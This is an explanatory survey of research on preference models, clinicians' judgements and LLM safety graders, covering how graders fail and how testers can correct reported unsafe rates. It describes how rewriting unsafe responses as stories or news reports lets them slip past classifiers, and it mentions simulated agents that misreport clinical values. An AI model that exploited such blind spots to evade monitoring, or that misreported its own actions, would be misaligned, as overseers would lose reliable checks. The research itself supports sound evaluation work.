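A general preference model can represent cycles because it takes both responses at once and outputs the chance that the first one wins. But without a score for each response, developers need another goal for the policy. One option is Nash learning, which treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-judge cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning assumes that the preference model is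 accurate and that winning comparisons is the right goal, however small the margins.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead maximises the chance of beating the reference policy, with the usual KL penalty. The outcome then depends on the reference policy. If that policy gives B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, the best reply is A, which wins 57% of the time. If developers then made A the new reference, the best reply would be C.

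Developers can estimate how often a new policy would win with a preference model, or by reweighting the recorded judgements to match the new policy's responses, as in off-policy correction. The first estimate is wrong if the preference model is wrong. Reweighting fails if developers misjudge the original policy's probabilities, as they may when the responses came from someone else's model.

Xu and colleagues combine a preference model with reweighting. They start with the model's prediction and add a reweighted average of its errors on the recorded judgements. If the preference model is right, those errors average to zero, so wrong weights add no bias. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the preference model's bias. Statisticians call this property double robustness. If both parts are slightly wrong, the bias is proportional to the product of their errors, so halving both errors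 cuts it to a quarter. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much more common any response becomes than it was under the original policy, which rules out responses that the original policy never produced.

The estimate was tested on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the judge and a true win rate of 68.1%. Replacing the preference model's output with random numbers broke that model, and using the wrong reference policy broke the weights. The error became small as the data grew if either part was intact, but barely improved after 800 comparisons if both were broken.

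The results for trained policies are harder to interpret. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, the doubly robust method beat PPO, DPO and seven variants of DPO. But the known fault in that test was the reference policy, so the result is weak evidence of how the method handles judgements that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. A dialogue dataset is a better test because it probably contains such judgements. On that dataset, the doubly robust method with a Bradley-Terry model did about as well as DPO, and the version with a general preference model did best.

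Another remedy is to keep one measure of quality for all judges and model how the judges differ. *BA-DPO* (2026) builds on an earlier model that gives each judge a number for how much they favour one group of responses. Comparisons within a group isolate quality, and comparisons between groups are used to estimate each judge's bias. This method assumes that judges differ in no other way. It also can't detect a bias that they all share, because adding a point to the quality of every response in the group and subtracting a point from every judge's bias leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise argues that collecting more judgements doesn't average out a distortion common to many judges, such as the effect of distressing working conditions, though its calculations use illustrative numbers.

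### Clinicians' preferences and clinical safety

Judges can also follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly while judging the wrong thing. Developers may want to know which answer is safer but ask which is better. The choices then pass every test of whether they come from a single score, and only separate information about safety can reveal the mismatch.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had such information in *Preferred, Not Safer*. They analysed 26,804 pairwise judgements and more than 376,000 ratings from over 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians evaluated answers from 13 language models to 9,236 medical prompts in 76 specialties. They picked the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and rated answers from −2 to 2 on criteria that included accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or lower counted as a failure.

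The table shows six of the models in order of preference, using a Bradley-Terry score fitted to the choices.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

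The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Across the twelve models with published figures, preference scores and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06. Elhassan and colleagues report −0.61 in a figure, but that doesn't match their table. The models also didn't all answer the same questions. Some received more cases with images, including heart tracings, where 90% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A model's failure rate therefore partly reflects the difficulty of its cases.

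Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who made the choice also rated both answers.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Equal | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

When the ratings in Elhassan and colleagues' study differed, clinicians preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time and the more harmless one 93% of the time. The researchers stress that the preferred answer was often no safer than the other, as it was rated no higher on accuracy in 39% of comparisons and no higher on harmlessness in 46%. Nearly all of these were ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds. The choices and ratings therefore agreed much more closely than the paper's title suggests, although a clinician's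 overall impression of an answer may have influenced both.

Elhassan and colleagues used logistic regressions to test what predicted the choices, and compared them by a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a model no better than guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The safety ratings, accuracy and harmlessness, together reached 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, reached 0.59. Refusals and advice to seek help explained almost nothing. All the features together reached only 0.73, so the safety ratings and surface features largely carry the same information. Completeness is also an odd surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a warning sign can make an answer dangerous.

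Length may itself affect the judgements. Preferred answers tended to be longer, and the correlation between a model's preference score and its accuracy was 0.62 for short answers but 0.01 for long ones. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few models. In the same analysis, 23% of short answers and 50% of long ones failed on harmlessness, but no model in the main table has a failure rate above 18%, so the analysis and the table must use different ratings or models.

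Elhassan and colleagues then adjusted the ranking by reversing each vote in which a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on accuracy or harmlessness, and refitting the Bradley-Terry model. Several more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. Based on the rates in the table, the rule reverses at most about 6% of the votes that have both ratings. It can also favour the more harmful answer, because it reverses the vote when a clinician chooses the less harmful answer despite its lower accuracy.

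The adjusted ranking can't show when both answers are dangerous, because one of them is still preferred over the other. Elhassan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting failure rates on accuracy and harmlessness directly, alongside any ranking by preference.

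## How far do safety graders depart from human judgement, and can reported results be corrected?

Safety graders match people closely on some material and do little better than guessing on other material. The difference can come from details such as the style of the text or which model wrote it. Testers can correct a reported failure rate with a few hundred human labels, though this doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. It is safest to draw those labels from the same outputs the rate covers.

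For a grader that labels outputs safe or unsafe, sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that it clears. Human labels usually stand in for the truth.

A grader can go wrong because it is misspecified, because it learned from too few examples, or because the outputs differ from those it learned from. A correctly specified grader with enough varied examples would keep working when the mix of outputs changed, so errors that appear after such a change usually mean that the grader was also misspecified or had learned from too few examples. One could find out which by retraining it on many labelled examples of the new kind and checking whether the errors disappear, but none of the studies below did this.

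### Near-chance accuracy on hard cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four safety graders (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) against 6,642 human labels. The study gave four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Some requests were plain, and automated methods had altered others to get past refusals. People rated the responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

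For each combination of model and prompt type, the researchers then took equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The graders did only slightly better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Moving the cut-off between safe and unsafe wouldn't have helped much. On the Llama responses, JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the prompt type.

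These figures don't apply to ordinary outputs, because people labelled only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Only 22% of those were harmful (the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages). The sample therefore leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and includes many harmless responses that look harmful. It can't be used to estimate any grader's overall sensitivity or specificity.

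The variation between models, prompt types and topics suggests distribution shift. But Schwinn and colleagues compared their results with the higher agreement reported in earlier papers, rather than measuring the same graders on familiar outputs under the same labelling rules. Their rules also counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A grader with a stricter definition of harm would lose accuracy on such responses even if it applied that definition correctly.

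*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports much better agreement between a safety grader and a human on other material. One person labelled 185 responses from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The responses were in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Cohen's kappa for whether a response complied unsafely was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The result rests on one annotator, but it shows that safety graders' accuracy isn't always near chance.

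### Changing only the style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how style affects safety graders. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses, half of them unsafe, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the grader's verdicts on the originals, and their labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. Any change in a grader's errors therefore came almost entirely from style.

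The table shows the false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses that each grader called safe.

| Grader | Original | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |

The largest rise, 24 percentage points, is 12 of the 50 unsafe responses, so its exact size is uncertain. Bulleted lists made little difference to any grader. The story style made Llama Guard 3 slightly stricter, raising the share of safe responses it wrongly flagged from 12% to 18%.

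This is the clearest evidence that a changed distribution alone can cause errors, but it doesn't explain why the HarmBench classifier was so sensitive to style. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and the HarmBench classifier has 13 billion, so a model of this size can evidently learn a rule that still works after the rewriting. The classifier's sensitivity is therefore more likely to come from a gap in its training data than from a limit on what it can represent, but only retraining could confirm this.

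### Graders that keep their own definition of safety

Testers often write their own definition of "unsafe" into a grader's instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works with 13 graders, ten general language models and three built for safety. The graders classified requests that professional annotators had labelled. One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for help resources.

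On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed about 5%. Leaving the definition out changed their accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. A tester who measured only agreement under the usual definition would not notice how little the definition affected the graders' verdicts.

The researchers then gave the graders the same definitions without mentioning safety and asked them to sort requests into "1" and "2". This more than doubled the number of changed verdicts. The networks, requests and rules were the same in both cases, so limited capacity can't explain the whole failure. Training had apparently tied the word "unsafe" to a fixed boundary, which is closer to applying the wrong criterion than to misspecification.

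Alloula and colleagues also found errors that came from missing knowledge. They wrote 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, when the training data of many graders ended. Adding a sentence to explain the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.06. Some of these errors therefore came from too little data and could be fixed without retraining.

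Graders also disagree with one another, especially where it is unclear what "safe" means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade the same answers on six criteria. Some answers gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, and others responded to requests involving violence, crime or similar harms. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the English answers, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

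| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Does it include warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The graders agreed 74% of the time on whether regulated advice was safe, but most verdicts were "safe", so they would have agreed about as often by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe on the basis that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other graders rated nearly all of it safe. They seem to have disagreed about how to define "safe". Without human labels, the study can't show which graders were wrong, or whether misspecification, too little data or unfamiliar text caused the errors.

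### Errors that the grader can't see

An AI agent's final message may hide what it did during a task. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct records of agents working in a simulated hospital system and made 416 copies, each with one known error. Six open language models graded the originals and the copies separately. The labels came from the inserted errors, so the study measures how far the graders depart from those labels, not from human judgement.

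Its main measure is how much more often a grader flags a faulty record than the correct original. Without this comparison, a grader that flagged everything would seem perfect. When the graders had only the final answer, and the fault hadn't changed that answer, the difference was −1 percentage point, and they flagged 56% of the correct records. When they had the agent's actions, the hospital system's replies and the agent's reasoning, the average difference over all faults was 75 points.

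The answer-only grader is misspecified in the strict sense. Suppose an agent gives the same final answer whether it runs a required blood test or skips it. No function of that answer can tell the two cases apart, so a larger grader or more labels wouldn't help. Showing the grader the agent's actions and the system's replies would.

Some errors remained even with the full record. The difference was 83 to 93 points for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 45 points when the agent misreported a clinical value. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe" and found that nine mentioned the contradiction with the hospital record. In those nine, the grader had evidently found the error but didn't treat it as a reason to flag the record. The study can't establish whether training on such cases would change that.

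### Correcting a reported rate

Testers usually report the share of outputs that a grader flags, and this share mixes correct flags with false alarms. If $\theta$ is the true share of unsafe outputs, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the expected share of flagged outputs is

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

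Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled.

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is $(0.12 - 0.05)/0.75$, or 9.3%. The raw rate is too high because the 5% of safe transcripts that the grader wrongly flagged outnumbered the unsafe ones it missed.

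The corrected rate is uncertain because the calibration set is finite. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe transcripts in it, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 15%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, since most transcripts are safe and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects thousands of them. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would put about 157 of the 200 on safe transcripts and cut the standard error to 2.3 points.

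A tester collecting 200 new labels could instead ignore the grader, label a random sample of transcripts and count the unsafe ones. The standard error would be 2.1 points, lower than with either version of the correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a large random calibration set and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction beats human labels alone only if both rates exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, it does so only if the true rate of unsafe transcripts is between 17% and 83%, and many safety failures are rarer than 17%. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

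The correction is more attractive if testers can reuse an old calibration set instead of collecting new labels. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays unbiased when the true rate changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The studies of style and of different models give reason to doubt that they do.

### When the error rates have changed

Suppose testers apply the same grader to a new model that is exactly as unsafe as the old one but writes in a different style. The grader's sensitivity falls by 0.24 to 0.56, the largest drop that Eiras and colleagues measured when they changed only the style. The grader now flags 9.76% of transcripts. Correcting with the old sensitivity gives $(0.0976 - 0.05)/0.75$, or 6.3%, although the true rate is still 9.3%.

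The new model appears to be about a third safer, but the correction has made the mistake worse. The raw rate fell by 2.2 percentage points and the corrected rate by 3.0, because the correction divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, here 0.75, which magnifies any error that the new model introduces. More labels from the old model would only narrow the interval around 6.3%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem and calls the divisor $J$, after the statistician William Youden. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The bias from sharing one calibration between models is proportional to $1/J$, so it is worst for poor graders.

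Fiedler's example is about the accuracy of exam answers rather than safety. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared calibration widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

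Testers can look for this by labelling some outputs from each model and comparing $J$ between them, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the models can safely share a correction. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ wasn't statistically clear and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

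### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels from the outputs in question to estimate how far off the grader's average is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate for safe-or-unsafe verdicts as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big),$$

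where $\hat p$ is the share of all outputs that the grader flags, $m$ is the number of human labels, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the grader's and the person's verdicts on output $j$, with 1 for unsafe. The sum is the grader's overcount in the labelled sample.

For the new model, the grader flags 9.8% of 10,000 transcripts. Suppose people label 200 of them at random and find 19 unsafe, while the grader flags 20 of the same 200. The grader has overcounted by 1 in 200, or 0.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.3%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing that the grader's sensitivity had fallen.

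Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any number of labels, provided they come from the same distribution as the rest of the outputs. A bad grader makes it less precise, but not biased. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the loss of precision by giving the grader a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of the labelled outputs that people call unsafe and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of them that the grader flags. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original method, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses the human labels alone. The weight comes from the data and falls towards zero if the grader is useless. For the new model, the best weight is about 0.5.

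| Method for the new model | Average estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader | 9.8% | 0.3 |
| Correction with the old model's 200 labels | 6.3% | 2.8 |
| 200 new human labels alone | 9.3% | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 200 new labels | 9.3% | 2.1 |
| PPI++, 200 new labels | 9.3% | 1.8 |

The raw figure is close to the truth only by luck, because the grader's missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel. PPI++ is the most precise of the unbiased methods, but the gain is modest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses such gains as an effective number of labels,

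$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/N)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of outputs and $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.25, so 200 labels do the work of about 265. With the original sensitivity of 0.80 they would do the work of about 358. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader below 0.2.

In Arawjo's simulations, prediction-powered 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, as long as the labelled outputs were a random sample. The software from that work does not run with fewer than 15 labels per condition, and Arawjo suggests at least 30. Even 30 is too few for rare failures. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no unsafe outputs, in which case it provides no evidence about how many the grader misses. If people and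 the grader agree on every labelled output, the method treats the grader as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false positive and one imaginary false negative to the sample to prevent this.

The correction is worth applying even when the grader agrees well with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no verdicts, using a grader with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even a few errors can create an apparent difference if they mostly favour one side of the comparison.

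The intervals can also miss the true value when the grader is poor. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals with separate labels for each model kept close to 95% coverage. But in the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true gap was 4.8.

Reusing old labels is also risky because the grader's overcount depends on how often the model is unsafe. Suppose the grader keeps its original sensitivity and specificity, but a new model is unsafe only 2% of the time. The grader flags 6.5% of the new model's transcripts. Subtracting the old model's 2.7-point overcount gives 3.8%, while correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer, 2.0%. Lee and colleagues found the same bias in simulations. Labelling a fresh random sample of the new model's transcripts avoids both problems.

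All these methods adjust the average to match the human labels, whatever those labels measure. Clinicians, for example, may pick the answer they prefer overall when the testers want to know which is safer. The corrected rate would then measure overall preference instead of safety.

### Why a corrected average doesn't repair single verdicts

Many graders make decisions about individual outputs, such as which response to block or which transcript a person should read. In the original example, the grader flagged 1,200 of the 10,000 transcripts. About 747 of these were unsafe and 453 were safe, and it missed another 187 unsafe transcripts. The correction gives the right total of unsafe transcripts, 933, but it doesn't change any individual verdict or identify the 453 false alarms and 187 missed cases.

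False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of agent records contained a fault, only 25% of the best grader's warnings would be real, compared with 63% if 5% did. At the 1% rate, a hospital that blocked every flagged action would mostly block correct ones, even if it knew the overall fault rate exactly.

False flags also matter more when testers sample many responses, because they often count an attempt to get past a model's refusals as successful if the grader flags any response. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one flag. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the method that sampled the most responses looked the most successful, but it ranked last once they multiplied its success rate by the share of flags that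 were correct. Training a policy against a grader creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the training favours outputs that the grader misjudges.

Some researchers put an interval around each score instead of correcting the average. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests this with conformal prediction, which uses the grader's past errors to choose intervals wide enough to contain about 90% of the human scores. A wide interval suggests that a person should check the output. The tests covered summaries and reasoning, not safety. The 90% rate is an average over outputs similar to the calibration data, so it may not hold for outputs that a grader has selected.

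## Should a safety grader be fitted as a score or as a verdict?

If a safety grader has to decide whether a transcript is acceptable, it should usually learn that verdict directly. A score fitted only to comparisons can rank transcripts, but the comparisons don't determine which scores count as unsafe. This advice is mostly an inference from theory. No published experiment seems to fit both designs to the same safety judgements and compare their errors, and the closest tests also change other variables.

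### Three designs

To fit a safety grader as a score, testers ask judges which of two transcripts is more harmful, fit a harm score with the Bradley-Terry model, and flag every transcript above a cut-off. The cut-off is hard to choose because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the level by making the scores sum to zero. That is enough for a ranking, but zero then means average harm for that batch, and adding a thousand harmless transcripts would raise the score of every other transcript. If judges only ever compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt can shift separately, so the comparisons don't support any cut-off that holds across prompts.

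A grader fitted as a verdict outputs the probability that a transcript is unsafe. It can learn this from safe and unsafe labels, or from comparisons with a borderline transcript that the testers chose to mark the threshold.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) combines a score with verdicts. Its harm score learns from comparisons and labels together, and it treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the loss, which for one pair is

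$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1\, c(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2\, c(y_2)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the harm score, $y_1$ is the more harmful response, and each $s$ is $1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term fits the score to rank $y_1$ above the less harmful response, and the other two fit it to be above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

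A **comparator** is a grader that takes two transcripts together and picks the worse one, like the general preference models in Nash learning. Its answer doesn't show whether both transcripts are dangerous or both are harmless.

### The closest experiments

In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on verdicts, comparisons, or both, and tested each version on single responses. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the two possible verdicts, where 100 is perfect.

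| Criterion | Before training | Verdicts only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 91.3 |
| Harmful or offensive content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 89.6 |
| Average of six criteria | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 90.4 |

Training the judge on comparisons alone barely improved its verdicts. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a judge can rank two responses correctly without being able to place the boundary between them. However, the test also differed from this judge's training, which had only presented responses in pairs. The judge wrote a reason and a verdict instead of producing a score, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fitted score would do once a few labels had set its cut-off.

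The advantage of using both is less certain. That version trained on almost twice as many examples, each version had only one training run, and the gain on harmful content was no larger than the variation between repeated tests.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared the Safe RLHF harm score with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. One test response said that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored this harmless answer 0.80, which counted as unsafe, while the classifier scored it 0.05. They attribute this error to training on comparisons. Ranking $k$ responses produces $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so training the model to separate two safe responses can push one of them above the threshold for unsafe.

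That can happen, but it isn't inevitable. If the comparisons and labels never conflict, a flexible enough score can satisfy them all, so the problem arises only with noisy judgements, a limited model or incomplete training. The two graders also had different training data and architectures, so the test can't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

### A score that ranks the worst case too low

An invented example shows what can go wrong when the model is too simple. Each transcript either contains technical detail or doesn't, and either concerns a hazardous topic or doesn't. Detail makes an ordinary answer safer, as when someone asks how to fit a smoke alarm, but makes an answer about a hazardous topic more dangerous. Testers want to flag any transcript with harm above 2.

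| Transcript | True harm | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Clear |
| Detail only | −1 | Clear |
| Topic only | 1 | Clear |
| Detail and topic | 3 | Flag |

Suppose the scoring model is additive, so it gives detail and topic separate weights and can't change the weight on detail according to the topic. It can't represent true harm, because detail lowers harm by 1 on an ordinary topic and raises it by 2 on a hazardous one. It can still get every verdict right by giving one point for detail and one for a hazardous topic, then flagging any transcript with more than 1.5 points. Fitting the verdict should help most in cases like this, where the model class contains a perfect decision rule but not the true score.

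Now suppose judges compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The topic is then the same in both, and the answers differ only in detail. If 10% of the comparisons concern hazardous topics, the judges call the detailed answer more harmful 33% of the time, and the fitted weight on detail, $a$, has to match that:

$$\sigma(a) = 0.9\,\sigma(-1) + 0.1\,\sigma(2) \approx 0.33, \qquad a \approx -0.71.$$

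The score therefore treats detail as a sign of safety everywhere, and it ranks the worst transcripts below the ones that only mention the topic. No cut-off can fix this, because any cut-off low enough to flag the worst transcripts also flags the topic-only ones. The weight on detail becomes positive only when hazardous topics make up more than about 38% of the comparisons. It is 0.30 at 50% and 2 at 100%.

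As in the earlier length example, the problem would not show up in overall accuracy, because the score still orders nine out of ten pairs correctly.

Real graders are large networks that can easily learn how two such obvious features interact. The additive model represents a grader that misses some subtler interaction, and how often real graders miss such interactions is unknown.

### Fitting the verdict can fail too

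Suppose the testers instead fit a verdict, using comparisons with a borderline transcript whose harm is exactly 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges call a transcript with harm $h$ worse than the borderline one with probability $\sigma(h-2)$. This probability exceeds 50% only for the most harmful transcript, so following the majority of judges would give the correct verdict on every transcript.

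The testers fit an additive model to these judgements by maximum likelihood. Nearly all the transcripts are on ordinary topics, and these fix the baseline log-odds at −2 and the weight on detail at −1. The few hazardous transcripts, half of them detailed, can then influence only the weight on topic, which comes out at 2.5. The model therefore gives a hazardous transcript log-odds of 0.5 if it lacks detail and −0.5 in the worst case, when it is detailed.

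| Transcript | True chance of "worse than borderline" | Fitted, nearly all ordinary topics | Fitted, all four kinds equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Detail only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Topic only | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Detail and topic | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the grader in the third column flags the topic-only transcripts and clears the dangerous ones. It misclassifies every transcript on a hazardous topic, even though it was fitted directly to verdicts with unlimited data. It ranks topic-only transcripts above dangerous ones until hazardous topics make up about 13% of the transcripts, again assuming that half of them are detailed.

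Fitting by likelihood causes the failure here, as it did for the shop owner whose demand model was wrong. Likelihood rewards accurate probabilities on common transcripts, even when those probabilities are far from the cut-off. We can avoid the failure by choosing the rule that disagrees with the judges least often. The 1.5-point rule has the fewest expected disagreements in any mix that contains all four kinds of transcript. If the topic-only kind never appears, a rule that flags every hazardous topic does equally well on the data.

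Ordinary training can't minimise a count of wrong verdicts directly, because a tiny change in the model's weights usually changes no verdicts. It is simpler to give the four kinds equal weight, which produces the right verdicts, as the last column of the table shows. Testers can also collect cleaner labels. If experts always labelled the four kinds correctly, an additive rule could separate safe from unsafe perfectly, and maximum likelihood would find such a rule even if hazardous transcripts were rare.

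Some testers might prefer to count each missed danger as ten false alarms. In this example, that would be a poor precaution because the judgements are noisy. The rule would flag any transcript with more than a 9% chance of being called worse than the borderline one, including ordinary answers with no detail. The tenfold weight belongs on the true verdict, not on each judge's vote.

### Matching the design to the use

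To estimate how often a model produces unsafe outputs, testers need either a verdict on each output or a score with a cut-off set using labels. In both cases, they need to correct the reported rate with human labels. A comparator can't provide the rate unless every comparison includes a borderline transcript.

A comparator may not rank models by safety, even if it is excellent. In the example, model A always gives detail, model B never does, and 90% of prompts concern ordinary topics. A comparator that matched the judges perfectly would rate B's answer worse 67% of the time. A also has lower average harm, at −0.6 against 0.1 for B. But 10% of A's answers are dangerous, and none of B's are. Testers who care about dangerous answers should therefore rank models by the rate of those answers.

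Comparators are better suited to choosing between two answers to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the top-scored answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random pick.

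Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two-thirds of pairs had tied scores. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Landesberg found that the advantage was less consistent when choosing among four answers with a limited number of comparisons. The study measured general quality, not safety, and prompted GPT-5 for both tasks, so its results are more relevant to how to question a grader than to how to fit one.

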